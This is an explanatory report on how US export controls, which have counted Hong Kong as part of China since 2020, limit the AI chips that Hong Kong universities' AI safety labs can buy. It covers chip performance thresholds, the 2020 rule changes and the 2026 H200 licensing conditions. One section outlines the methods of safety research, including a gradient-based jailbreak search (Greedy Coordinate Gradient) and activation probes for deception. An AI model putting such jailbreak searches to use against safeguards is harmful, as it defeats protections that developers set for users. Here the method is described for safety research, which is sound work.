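# US export controls on Hong Kong since 2020 and the computing power available to its universities

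## What do US export controls regulate, and why do AI safety labs need the chips?

The United States restricts the sale of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China, and since 2020 it has counted Hong Kong as part of China for that purpose. A Hong Kong university buying these chips therefore faces the same US rules as one in Beijing, although Hong Kong has its own legal system, customs territory and research funding. The rules affect Hong Kong researchers who study the safety of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because much of their work consists of running and altering models on the restricted chips. Hong Kong has eight publicly funded universities: the University of Hong Kong, the Chinese University of Hong Kong, the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, City University of Hong Kong, Hong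 Kong Baptist University, Lingnan University and the Education University of Hong Kong.

### How the regulations work

The relevant US export controls are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. BIS's *Part 732*, the step-by-step guide within the regulations, lists five facts that determine whether a shipment needs a license: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do (financing a weapons program, for instance).

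Exporters classify their items using the Commerce Control List, which BIS maintains and which gives each entry a code. The relevant codes are 3A090, for advanced AI chips, and 4A090, for computers that contain them. Exporters are responsible for any mistakes in classification, but they can ask BIS for a ruling. Goods that are subject to the EAR but not on the list get the code EAR99, and most of them can be shipped without a license.

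For many entries, the exporter next consults the Country Chart, a grid of destinations against reasons for control. An X where the two meet means that the exporter needs a license. BIS gives the example of a fictional item worth $10,000, bound for Chad and controlled for national security and anti-terrorism reasons. The chart has an X for Chad under national security, so the exporter must apply for a license unless a license exception applies, which is a standing permission to export under stated conditions. One exception for this item has a $5,000 limit, so it does not apply. Another may apply, but the exporter must read its conditions before relying on it.

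For advanced chips, classified under 3A090, the exporter uses a separate section of the regulations instead of the chart's regional stability column. In that section, the license requirement depends on country groups. Country Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo. China is one of them, and for export control purposes it includes Hong Kong, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster's account of the rule in force since November 19, 2026.

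An export can require a license because of its recipient or intended use, even when the item and destination alone would not require one. These restrictions cover everything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 goods. The November rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), added one aimed at data centers outside the United States that supply large amounts of computing power over a network to companies headquartered in a D:5 country. Under a January 2026 rule published in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, BIS's policy is to refuse applications to send advanced chips to an organization headquartered in a D:5 country, even if the chips will be located elsewhere. So a Hong Kong university could not expect easier treatment by having its server delivered to Singapore.

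These controls are technically license requirements rather than bans. *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the government "prohibits" exports by requiring a license and announcing that it will review applications with a presumption of denial, meaning that it will refuse them unless there is a strong reason to agree. Since January 2026, some chips bound for users in China have been eligible for case-by-case review, a milder policy. For any chip, whether the exporter needs a license is therefore a separate question from how likely BIS is to grant one.

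The regulations also apply to items that move entirely outside the United States. BIS's *Part 734*, which sets out the regulations' scope, defines a reexport as a shipment from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer as a change of end user or end use within a single country. A Hong Kong university that gave a controlled server to another local institution would be making an in-country transfer, and would have to check whether that also needed a license. Published software and the results of fundamental research mostly fall outside the EAR, though some encryption software is an exception. This exclusion appears to cover published code and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The controls therefore mainly affect a university lab's access to hardware.

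### Why the rules cover chips made in Asia

Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips at issue, has them made in Taiwan. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made abroad is still subject to the EAR if the chip, or the major equipment in the plant that made it, is the direct product of certain US technology or software. CSIS gives the example of Samsung and SK Hynix, two South Korean companies whose memory chips fall under US control because they are made with American equipment. For advanced AI chips, the rule applies to every destination, and Morrison Foerster reports that BIS kept that scope in November 2026.

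### How BIS measures a chip

BIS does not list forbidden chips by name in entry 3A090. It sets thresholds of performance, and the main measure is total processing performance (TPP). BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the highest number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second, that the chip can theoretically perform. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and an AI model's computation consists mostly of such steps. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Bit length is the size, in bits, of the numbers being multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their TPPs.

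In practice this means taking the operations per second on the manufacturer's datasheet, in trillions, and multiplying by the bit length. Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip from 2022, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulate steps:

2 × 494.5 × 16 ≈ 15,800

Including the bit length keeps TPP from favoring one number format over another. An H100 does about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, but each number is half as long, so the TPP is the same. When formats give different results, the highest one counts. Nvidia also advertises a figure of about 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second for the H100, which assumes that the chip can skip half the arithmetic because many of the numbers are zero. BIS excludes that figure because TPP uses the rate for "dense" calculation, in which nothing is skipped.

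The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives the example of a smaller chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. Multiplying 300 by 16 gives a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, the threshold at which the stricter half of entry 3A090 applies to chips of any size. The H100's TPP is more than three times that. Chips below 4,800 can still be controlled based on their performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. This measure covers small chips that are fast for their size, which a buyer could otherwise combine in larger numbers.

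### What memory, speed and links each limit

TPP measures only arithmetic, and a lab can run short of other resources first, such as memory. The chips in question are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which developers use to train and run most AI models. A language model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a GPU has to hold in its own memory while it works. A parameter stored at 16 bits takes up two bytes, so a model with 7 billion parameters needs 14 gigabytes for its weights alone. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. If a model does not fit, researchers can store its weights less precisely, spread it over several GPUs or pick a smaller model. They can also move weights in and out of the computer's ordinary memory, but this is too slow for most experiments.

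Training a model takes more memory than running it. For each parameter it adjusts, the training program keeps a gradient (a number indicating which way and how strongly to change the parameter) and usually two running averages. It must also store intermediate results from each pass through the model. A GPU with more than enough memory to run a model may need several times as much to train it.

Speed determines how long a job takes and how many jobs a group can finish before a deadline. For training and for reading long prompts, the relevant speed is roughly what TPP measures. Writing text also depends on how fast the GPU can read its memory, because a model produces one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each token the GPU has to read essentially all the weights. An H100 can read about 3,350 gigabytes a second, so it can read the 7-billion-parameter model's 14 gigabytes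 of weights about 240 times a second. This limits a single conversation with that model to about 240 tokens a second, however fast the chip does arithmetic. Researchers get around this by processing many prompts at once, so that one reading of the weights serves them all. Under the January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, a chip qualifies for case-by-case review only if it stays below limits on both TPP and "total DRAM bandwidth", the rate at which data moves between the processor and its memory chips.

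Links between chips matter when a model or a training job needs more than one GPU. If researchers split each layer of the model across several GPUs, those GPUs must exchange partial results at every layer, for every token. If each GPU instead holds a full copy of the model and trains on its own share of the data, the GPUs must pool their gradients at every step. Either way, slow links leave processors waiting. AI servers, called nodes when they are part of a cluster, usually hold eight GPUs with fast direct connections, and the network between nodes is several times slower. Chips with the same TPP can have very different link speeds. Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 that it made for the Chinese market in 2023, had the same TPP as the H100, but its links ran at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. A user would have noticed almost no difference on a job that fitted on one chip.

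### What safety labs do with the chips

Most safety research on language models starts from a model that someone else has already trained, so it needs far less computing power than training one. How much less depends on the experiment. The main divide is between white-box research, which uses a model's internal parameters, and black-box research, which only sends the model inputs and reads its outputs.

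The simplest use of a GPU is to run an open-weight model and observe how it behaves. A researcher might send it several thousand harmful requests and count the refusals, then repeat the test in Cantonese or with the request hidden inside a story. The lab can test only models that fit in its available memory. With enough memory, the tests need fairly little computing power and are easy to divide among separate machines without fast links between them.

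Searching for jailbreaks with gradients is more demanding. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. In methods such as Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the researcher adds a string of arbitrary tokens to a forbidden request and chooses the opening of a compliant answer as the target. The program uses the gradient to estimate which replacement tokens at each position in the string would make that opening more likely. It tests a few hundred of these replacements on the model, keeps the best and repeats the process. With 512 candidates a round and 500 rounds, it runs the model 256,000 times to produce one string. The lab needs memory for the weights and for the intermediate results used to compute the gradient, but speed is usually the main constraint. The method requires white-box access because it uses gradients, which companies selling access to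 closed models don't provide, though strings found on open models sometimes work on closed ones too.

Reading a model's internals also requires the weights. Researchers record the activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers as it processes text, and look for patterns associated with behavior such as deception or recognizing a harmful request. A probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input, can be trained in minutes on an ordinary computer once the activations have been recorded. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into thousands of more interpretable features, take much more computing power and storage. One layer of a mid-sized model may yield 4,096 numbers per token, or about 8 kilobytes at 16 bits. A billion tokens would take up about 8 terabytes, so researchers can run out of storage before they run out of GPU memory.

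Training defenses requires the most computing hardware. The usual method is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, for example on jailbreak attempts paired with refusals. Full fine-tuning changes every parameter and needs the full memory required for training, which for larger models means several GPUs with fast links. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small added set, which cuts the memory needed for gradients and running averages to a small fraction. Many academic groups use LoRA for that reason, but a defense that works with it may behave differently under full fine-tuning, and a lab without the hardware for full fine-tuning cannot check. Adversarial training needs even more computation because the program also searches for new attacks during training.

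A safety lab needs no GPUs of its own to query closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT series or Anthropic's Claude. The researcher sends prompts over the internet and pays by the token. This black-box work is the only way for outsiders to test most of the strongest models. It requires an account, and whether someone in Hong Kong can open one depends on each company's terms as well as US law.

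## What did the United States change for Hong Kong in 2020?

Until 2020, US exporters treated Hong Kong and mainland China as separate destinations, and they could send many goods to Hong Kong that needed a license for the mainland. Congress had provided for this arrangement in the *United States-Hong Kong Policy Act of 1992*, before Britain returned Hong Kong to China in 1997.

Section 201(a) of the act kept US laws applying to Hong Kong after July 1, 1997 in the same way as before. Section 202 lets the president suspend section 201(a) for a particular law by executive order if he finds Hong Kong "not sufficiently autonomous" to justify different treatment from China under that law. The president can end the suspension if he finds that Hong Kong has regained enough autonomy, and must then publish a notice in the Federal Register.

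Congress also recommended, but did not require, that the United States treat Hong Kong as fully autonomous from China in economic and trade matters. It recommended that the United States support Hong Kong's access to sensitive technologies controlled through COCOM, the Cold War committee in which Western allies coordinated their export controls, as long as the United States was satisfied that Hong Kong was protecting those technologies from improper use or export.

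### What separate treatment meant in practice

Hong Kong had its own row on the Country Chart. It also received "favorable treatment" in licensing because it ran its own import and export controls and cooperated with the international export control regimes, according to BIS's *Hong Kong*, a guidance page still online in December 2020.

Christopher Ford, then a senior State Department official, described the benefits from the government's side in *U.S. National Security Export Controls and Hong Kong* (2020). BIS put Hong Kong in Country Group B, for places it did not consider a national security concern, and put China in Group D with Russia and Venezuela. Some items controlled under the Wassenaar Arrangement, COCOM's successor, could go to Hong Kong without a license. Others could go under license exceptions, so US officials often did not know what Hong Kong was receiving.

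A license for Hong Kong was usually valid only there, and an exporter sending goods through Hong Kong to the mainland had to follow the rules for China. Some items that could enter Hong Kong without a license needed one for reexport to the mainland. But Ford pointed out that certain exceptions removed this requirement, so a Hong Kong company might lawfully reexport goods to the mainland that an American company could not have sent there directly.

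### The steps of 2020

On May 21, 2020, a spokesperson for China's National People's Congress (NPC) announced that the NPC would consider national security legislation for Hong Kong. On May 27, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo certified to the US Congress that Hong Kong no longer warranted the treatment it had received under US law before July 1997. Two days later, President Donald Trump said his administration would begin to end that treatment.

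BIS acted first, on June 30, by suspending the license exceptions that were available for Hong Kong but not for the mainland. Its regulations allow it to suspend any license exception without notice, so it did not need a presidential order. BIS's *Revision to the Export Administration Regulations* (2020), published on July 31, lists 13 exceptions that were suspended in whole or in part, including those for low-value shipments, computers, replacement parts, and technology and software. The suspension also affected employers of Hong Kong nationals, because under US law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export to that person's country. Employers who had already given Hong Kong nationals access to technology under one of these exceptions had until August 28 before they needed a license.

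On July 14, Trump issued *Executive Order 13936* (2020). He used section 202 of the 1992 act to suspend Hong Kong's separate treatment under six statutes or parts of statutes, including the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the legal basis for most of BIS's work. The others concerned arms exports, immigration, foreign investment and labels of origin on imported goods. In a separate legal step, he declared a national emergency over Hong Kong, which allowed the government to freeze the assets of people it held responsible for the crackdown there. Trump gave agencies 15 days to start changing their regulations. He also told officials to take steps to end the Fulbright exchange program with China and Hong Kong, and to suspend US Geological Survey cooperation with an institute at the Chinese University of Hong Kong.

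The last step was BIS's *Removal of Hong Kong as a Separate Destination* (2020), which took effect when it was published on December 23. BIS held no public consultation because the 2018 act exempts such rules from the requirement to hold one. Goods already on their way to Hong Kong without a license could continue until January 22, 2021.

### Before and after the December rule

| Provision | Before | From December 23, 2020 |
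|---|---|---|
| Commerce Country Chart | Hong Kong has its own entry | BIS deletes the entry; China's applies |
| Country groups | A:6 and B | China's groups: D:1 (national security), D:3 (chemical and biological weapons), D:4 (missile technology) and D:5 (US arms embargo) |
| Tier in the license exception for computers | Tier 1 | Tier 3, as part of China |
| Restrictions on military end uses and end users in China | Do not cover Hong Kong | Cover Hong Kong |
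| Policy on license applications | Separate from China's | China-specific policies apply |
| Entity List and Unverified List | Hong Kong names under a separate heading | BIS moves them under China |
| Validated end-user program | Closed to Hong Kong | Open to Hong Kong |

Several of these changes formalized what BIS had already done in the summer. For example, exporters could no longer use the Tier 1 part of the computer exception for Hong Kong after June 30, so the formal move to Tier 3 added no further restriction. BIS expected the new country groups to have about the same effect on license exceptions as the July rule.

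In a larger change, Hong Kong lost its own row on the chart. From then on, an exporter needed a license for Hong Kong whenever the same item needed one for China, even if the item had never needed one for Hong Kong before, and BIS reviewed the application under its policies for China. BIS wrote in its *New China/Hong Kong Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (February 2021) that it would generally treat Hong Kong like "any other city in mainland China".

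The military rules added a license requirement for the items they cover when the goods are for a military use or a military user. BIS said in February 2021 that its general policy would be to deny these license applications. Other rules restricted certain microprocessors for military use. These rules would not normally cover a civilian computer science department, but a supplier could now have reason to ask about a university's defense projects or partners.

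Placing Hong Kong in Group D:1 also widened BIS's control over some goods made outside the United States with American technology. But organizations in Hong Kong could now apply to become validated end users, which BIS approves in advance to receive specified goods without a separate license for each shipment.

### What stayed different

BIS kept some references to Hong Kong in the regulations because the city still operates its own customs and export control systems. For certain licenses to export to the mainland, the exporter must obtain an end-user statement from the Chinese government confirming who will use the goods and how. BIS does not require this statement for Hong Kong, though it can ask for other supporting documents case by case.

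Export filings also still list Hong Kong separately from China, because it remains a separate place in U.S. trade statistics. In its *Census Clarification on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Mandatory Filing Requirements* (2020), the U.S. Census Bureau told exporters to keep entering "HK" as the country of destination for goods bound for the city. They also had to follow the mandatory filing rules for China, which require a filing for nearly every shipment of an item on the Commerce Control List.

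The third difference is that exporters to Hong Kong need paperwork that exporters to the mainland do not. BIS's *Revised China/Hong Kong Recordkeeping Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2021) explains that before shipping an item controlled under an international regime, the exporter must have a copy of the buyer's Hong Kong import license or a written statement from the Hong Kong government that none is needed. BIS introduced this requirement in 2017 and kept it after the December rule. It does not apply to items that only the United States controls. BIS placed the later AI chip entries under regional stability and anti-terrorism controls, which do not trigger the requirement, so it probably does not apply to a chip unless the chip also falls under a control that does.

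### Does Hong Kong enforce the US rules?

Hong Kong enforces its own strategic trade law. The city's Trade and Industry Department licenses imports and exports of goods on the international control lists, according to the Commerce Department's *Strategic Trade Controls for Exports to Hong Kong & Macau*. The United States draws on the same lists, so the two systems often cover the same goods. They differ where the United States has added its own controls. They also differ on technology sent electronically, which Hong Kong did not control, according to a 2021 BIS report.

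The Trade and Industry Department may ask an applicant for evidence that a shipment left the United States lawfully. US law can therefore indirectly affect Hong Kong's licensing, but this does not make the department responsible for enforcing the EAR, and a shipment that is legal under Hong Kong law can still violate US law.

US officials enforce the controls themselves, mostly through the exporters. BIS, which has an export control officer in Hong Kong, conducts end-use checks, in which an official visits the buyer before or after a shipment to confirm who has the goods and what they are for. If BIS cannot complete a check, it may examine the buyer's future applications more closely or put the buyer on the Unverified List or the Entity List. Either listing would make it harder for the buyer to purchase many kinds of American goods.

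BIS's current guidance page, *Hong Kong export controls*, also lists warning signs for exporters, including buyers with no physical premises in the city, deliveries to a logistics company, and contacts who do not appear in a company or university directory. An established university ordering a server for its own campus should pass these checks easily, though its supplier may need time to document this. Passing the checks does not remove a license requirement.

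### Why the United States did it

In both the July and December rules, BIS said it was acting because someone in Hong Kong might divert sensitive American technology to unauthorized users in mainland China, or to Iran or North Korea. The agency argued that the national security law had undermined Hong Kong's autonomy and so increased this risk. It wrote in July that the US government could "no longer distinguish" between exporting controlled items to Hong Kong and exporting them to the mainland. BIS added that the action targeted the Chinese government rather than the residents of Hong Kong.

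Neither rule cites a case of diversion or estimates how much had occurred. The argument rests on a legal and political judgment that Beijing could now get what it wanted from people and companies in Hong Kong. Ford's account suggests that the concern was older than the security law. Ford traced it to China's "military-civil fusion" policy, which aims to put civilian technology to military use, and had called for changes to US export controls on China as early as July 2018. According to Ford, the license exceptions for Hong Kong were already a weakness, and the events of 2019 and 2020 made them impossible to defend.

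Beijing disputes the US reasoning and considers the national security law necessary to restore stability after the mass protests of 2019, according to the Associated Press report *China signals US could restore preferential trade privileges for Hong Kong* (ABC News, 2026). The Chinese and Hong Kong governments have called on Washington to respect China's sovereignty and Hong Kong's rule of law, and to resume normal trade with the city.

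### Did the 2020 rule cut Hong Kong off from AI chips?

The performance limits that cut Hong Kong off from advanced AI chips did not exist in December 2020. BIS introduced them on October 7, 2022, along with the entries 3A090 and 4A090. Between those dates, a Hong Kong university could buy an AI server without a license whenever a civilian university in Shanghai could. Nvidia was still selling the A100, its leading data-center chip at the time, to Chinese customers.

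BIS did not expect the December rule to produce many new license applications. It estimated that the rule would add four hours of paperwork a year, at a cost of $120. At BIS's figure of 42.5 minutes per application, that is between five and six applications a year. Agencies often make such estimates loosely, and this one did not count the effect of the July suspension. Still, the estimate makes it unlikely that the December rule itself stopped a large trade in computers.

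The 2020 rule made later controls on China apply to Hong Kong automatically. BIS therefore did not have to mention Hong Kong when it wrote the 2022 chip rule for China. BIS's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2023) confirm that the restrictions cover the city because it "has the same license requirements as China". Relaxed rules should carry over in the same way, so the case-by-case review that BIS has offered since January 2026 for some chips bound for China should also apply to Hong Kong.

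### Would Hong Kong have been covered anyway?

Macau is also a Special Administrative Region of China. Portugal returned it in 1999, and Congress passed a similar policy act for it that year. Unlike Hong Kong, Macau kept its separate entry in the export regulations after 2020, so the chip rule of October 2022 did not cover it.

The gap lasted about three months. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the chip controls to Macau from January 17, 2023. It added Macau by name to seven entries on the control list, including 3A090 and 4A090, and to the rules on chips made abroad with American technology. BIS cited the risk that chips could be diverted from Macau to the mainland, and China's heavy investment in a special economic zone to develop semiconductors there. It also stated that Macau would remain a separate destination and described US policy as supporting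 its autonomy.

Separate status did not protect Macau from the chip controls, and it probably would not have protected Hong Kong for long. The diversion argument is at least as strong for Hong Kong, which BIS describes as a frequent transshipment point for goods shipped around the world. The 1992 act would have done little to prevent this, because Congress supported Hong Kong's access to sensitive technology only if the technology was safe there.

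The comparison is imperfect because Hong Kong had a longer record of cooperating on export controls. If Washington had still regarded Hong Kong as autonomous in 2022, the city's government might have won better terms, such as easier licensing for universities. No one can test that, but a plausible estimate is that without the 2020 changes, Hong Kong labs would have had a few more months to buy unrestricted chips before BIS named Hong Kong in the rules, as it did Macau.

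Hong Kong would still have been better off being treated like Macau than as part of China. BIS restricted Macau under particular entries and rules and kept it a separate destination for everything else. The change for Hong Kong applied across the regulations, so it also covered laboratory instruments, software and technology unrelated to AI wherever these need a license for China.

### Has the United States reconsidered?

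In the 2020 order, Trump said he would reconsider if changes in China's actions made Hong Kong sufficiently autonomous again. Instead, he and President Joe Biden renewed the national emergency annually for five years, until Trump let it expire in July 2026. China Daily's *US terminates executive order on Hong Kong* (2026) gives the date as July 14, and the US Treasury announced the decision three days later.

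The headlines suggested a return to the old arrangement. Reuters' *US Hong Kong status revoked by Trump, drawing praise from China* (2026) described the decision as a partial restoration of Hong Kong's special status. China's commerce ministry called it an important step in carrying out an agreement from trade talks in Madrid the year before. The Hong Kong government also welcomed it, noting a "positive shift" in US policy in the Information Services Department's *US lifts HK emergency status* (2026).

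The emergency mattered less for export controls than the rest of the order did. It supported the sanctions on individuals, and the Treasury explained the lapse as a way to remove sanctions that duplicated those under other laws. The Treasury kept 38 of the 49 people affected under sanctions. Trump had ended Hong Kong's separate treatment in export law under section 202 of the 1992 act, and BIS had issued its December rule under the Export Control Reform Act. Neither power depends on a national emergency. Under the 1992 act, the president ends the suspension by finding that Hong Kong has regained enough autonomy and giving notice in the Federal Register. The Treasury's explanation, as Reuters reported it, included no such finding.

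The Associated Press wrote on July 17 that the full implications were not clear, and the Chinese commerce ministry spoke of the whole order ending, not only the emergency. BIS's practice since then suggests that the whole order did not end. In its guidance at the end of July, BIS still told exporters to treat shipments to Hong Kong as shipments to China unless the regulations specified otherwise. Morrison Foerster gave the same reading in its account of the November 2026 rule.

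As of December 2026, the United States still treats Hong Kong as part of China for export controls. BIS would have to amend the regulations again to restore Hong Kong's separate entry. Even then, it could keep the chip restrictions by naming Hong Kong in them, as it did with Macau.

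## Which AI chips can lawfully be sold to a Hong Kong university now?

As of December 2026, suppliers can sell Hong Kong universities some of Nvidia's workstation and gaming cards without a US license. They need a license for the data-center chips that most AI laboratories use. BIS considers applications for the H200 and several older chips case by case if the exporter ships from the United States and meets a long list of conditions. It applies a presumption of denial to applications for Nvidia's newer Blackwell data-center chips.

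### How the limits moved between 2022 and 2025

The first restriction was a letter the US government sent Nvidia on August 26, 2022, requiring a license to export the A100 and the forthcoming H100 to China, including Hong Kong. BIS can bind a single company this way without publishing a rule. AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, received a similar letter. The government then let Nvidia keep handling A100 and H100 orders at its Hong Kong logistics center until September 2023, but the city's universities still could not buy the chips without a license.

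BIS turned the letters into a general rule on October 7, 2022, and part of it took effect the same day, according to a law firm's summary on JD Supra. The rule covered only chips that had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and links to other chips running at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The A100 met both thresholds. Nvidia cut the links to 400 gigabytes a second, kept the computing speed the same and sold the chip as the A800. It did the same with the H100 to make the H800. Hong Kong labs could buy both versions without a license until October 2023.

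The Bureau of Industry and Security then dropped the link threshold, so TPP and performance density alone decided whether a chip was controlled. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes the new rule as closing loopholes in the previous year's rule. The new rule took effect on November 17, 2023, but on October 23 the government told Nvidia to apply the limits to data-center chips immediately. The A800 and H800 now needed a license, as did the RTX 4090, Nvidia's fastest gaming card at the time.

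Nvidia designed its next chip for China, the H20, to fall just below the limits in the 2023 rule. The rule controls data-center chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a performance density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20 performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, and its density is about 2.9. Its memory is better than the H100's, with 96 gigabytes that can be read at 4,000 gigabytes a second. The H20 is therefore weak for training models but good for running them.

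In April 2025 the government closed this route too, again by letter. Nvidia told investors that it now needed a license to send the H20, or any chip matching its memory or link speeds, to China, including Hong Kong. The government said it was concerned that the chips could end up in a Chinese supercomputer. In July, Nvidia said officials had promised to grant licenses. The government granted the first ones in August, after Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15 percent of their revenue from such sales. These licenses covered particular customers, so the H20 still could not be sold freely.

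### Which chips the January 2026 rule covers

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee, according to the law firm Pillsbury. BIS put the decision into effect on January 15, 2026. It said in its press statement, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), that the chips would go to "approved customers". The exporter still needs a license for every sale.

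The new policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The A100, H100 and H200 are all within these limits. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, and so the same TPP of about 15,800, but its memory is faster, at 4,800 gigabytes a second. BIS can therefore now approve a chip with nearly seven times the H20's TPP. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of about 6,000 gigabytes a second, which suggests that BIS set the limits just above that chip's figures. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell data-center chip, exceeds both limits, with a TPP of roughly 36,000 and a bandwidth of roughly 8,000 gigabytes a second.

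The A800, H800 and H20, which Nvidia made for China and sold mainly there, probably do not benefit from the new policy, even though all three are inferior to the H200. The rule's summary in the Federal Register limits the policy to chips that were commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule. The rule also ties the number of chips that an exporter may send to China to its American sales of the same chip, so a chip with no American sales would have an allowance of zero.

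The rule mentions China and Macau but not Hong Kong, which the regulations have counted as part of China since 2020. A Hong Kong university could fall under both case-by-case review, because it is located in China, and a presumption of denial, because it is headquartered in a D:5 country. For such overlaps, the rule states that "this licensing policy" applies. The sensible reading is that this means case-by-case review, because otherwise the new policy would exclude nearly every Chinese buyer. A university would therefore have a better chance of getting an H200 delivered to its own campus than to a data center in Singapore.

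### What the exporter has to certify

BIS reviews an application case by case only if the exporter supplies the required certifications or commits to supplying them before shipment. Otherwise, BIS goes back to a presumption of denial.

Several of the certifications protect American buyers. The exporter must show that the sale will not delay existing or new orders from customers in the United States for any of its advanced chips. It must also show that production for China will not use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.

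Total exports of a chip to China and Macau also may not exceed 50 percent of the amount shipped to American customers for use in the United States, counted from the chip's launch to the date of the application. BIS measures both amounts in total TPP, but because the chips are identical, counting units gives the same result. If a company has shipped a million units to American customers for domestic use, it may send up to 500,000 to China and Macau. A university order for 64 chips would use very little of this allowance, but it would draw on the same allowance as orders from China's largest internet companies.

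An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must test each shipment there before export. The lab cannot have a financial stake in the exporter, the buyer or anyone else in the deal. It can test a sample that it chooses from the batch, and it confirms that the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, link speed and memory capacity do not exceed what the exporter stated in the application. BIS can disqualify a lab at any time, and an exporter using that lab then loses access to case-by-case review until it finds another.

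Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, so they must first be imported into the United States for this testing. The Computer & Internet Lawyer's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) points out that they would presumably incur a 25 percent tariff on arrival, under a measure that took effect the same day as the rule. This appears to be how the government collects the fee that Trump had announced. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government taxes the chips when they enter the country. If an H200 were valued at $30,000, the tariff would add $7,500, or $60,000 for a server with eight of them.

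The exporter must also describe the buyer's physical security and its procedures for screening users. It must confirm that the chips are not for military, nuclear, missile, or chemical or biological weapons purposes, and that no military user or organization on the Entity List will have remote access to them. If the buyer will rent out computing power, the exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users located or headquartered in China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Cuba or Venezuela.

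Universities usually give more people access to their clusters than a military site or a bank would. Students log in from home, visiting scholars get accounts, and departments share machines with partners elsewhere. Harbin Institute of Technology and Beihang University, two large mainland universities with defense research, are on the Entity List. If a Hong Kong professor gave a collaborator at either one an account on a licensed H200 server, that would contradict what the exporter had certified.

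One condition could affect how safety researchers publish. A buyer that provides computing power as a service must not transfer model weights trained on the chips to any user not disclosed in the license application, unless BIS authorizes it. The condition probably does not cover a laboratory that uses its own server for its own work, but it may cover a university that runs a central cluster for outside institutions. For such a university, releasing a fine-tuned model for anyone to download would be hard to reconcile with the condition. BIS does not explain how the condition fits with the general exclusion of published material from its regulations.

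### Buying from a local distributor

Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, another law firm's analysis, stresses this limit. Under the rule, reexports, exports from abroad and in-country transfers remain subject to a presumption of denial. An H200 going to a given university can therefore be reviewed under either policy, depending on its route.

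If a Hong Kong distributor brings in an H200 server from Taiwan or Singapore to fill a university's order, the shipment is a reexport or an export from abroad, and BIS will presumably refuse it. If the server is already in the distributor's Hong Kong warehouse, selling it to the university is an in-country transfer, which BIS will presumably refuse too. The H200s waiting in Hong Kong for shipment to mainland companies are therefore of no use to the city's own universities.

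The order has a chance only if the server is shipped from the United States under a license that names the university as the end user. A local distributor can still arrange the sale, take delivery and install the machine. Handing the server to the university should then count as the last step of the licensed export, not as a new transfer, but that depends on the terms of the license.

The applicant has to state how many of the chips have gone to American customers, show that American orders will not suffer and account for factory capacity. A Kowloon distributor would struggle to do this without help from Nvidia, which has the information. So a university may first have to persuade Nvidia or a large American server company to go through the process for a small order.

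### The main chips compared

The table gives approximate figures for the usual data-center version of each chip. They are calculated from the manufacturer's speeds, leaving out "sparse" figures, as BIS does. "Case by case" assumes an export from the United States with all the certifications.

| Chip | TPP | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Status for a Hong Kong university, December 2026 |
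|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 5,000 | 80 | 2,000 | License needed; case by case |
| A800 (80 GB) | 5,000 | 80 | 2,000 | License needed; probably presumption of denial, because Nvidia made it for China |
| H100 | 15,800 | 80 | 3,350 | License needed; case by case |
| H800 | 15,800 | 80 | 3,350 | License needed; probably presumption of denial, as for the A800 |
| H20 | 2,370 | 96 | 4,000 | Below the 2023 thresholds; Nvidia needs a license if the 2025 letter still stands |
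| H200 | 15,800 | 141 | 4,800 | License needed; case by case |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 180 | 8,000 | License needed; presumption of denial |
| RTX Pro 5500 | Below 4,800 if outside entry 3A090 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Reported as export-compliant; apparently no license for ordinary civilian use |
| RTX 5090 (gaming) | 6,700 | 32 | 1,800 | License needed, unless an exception based on advance notice applies |

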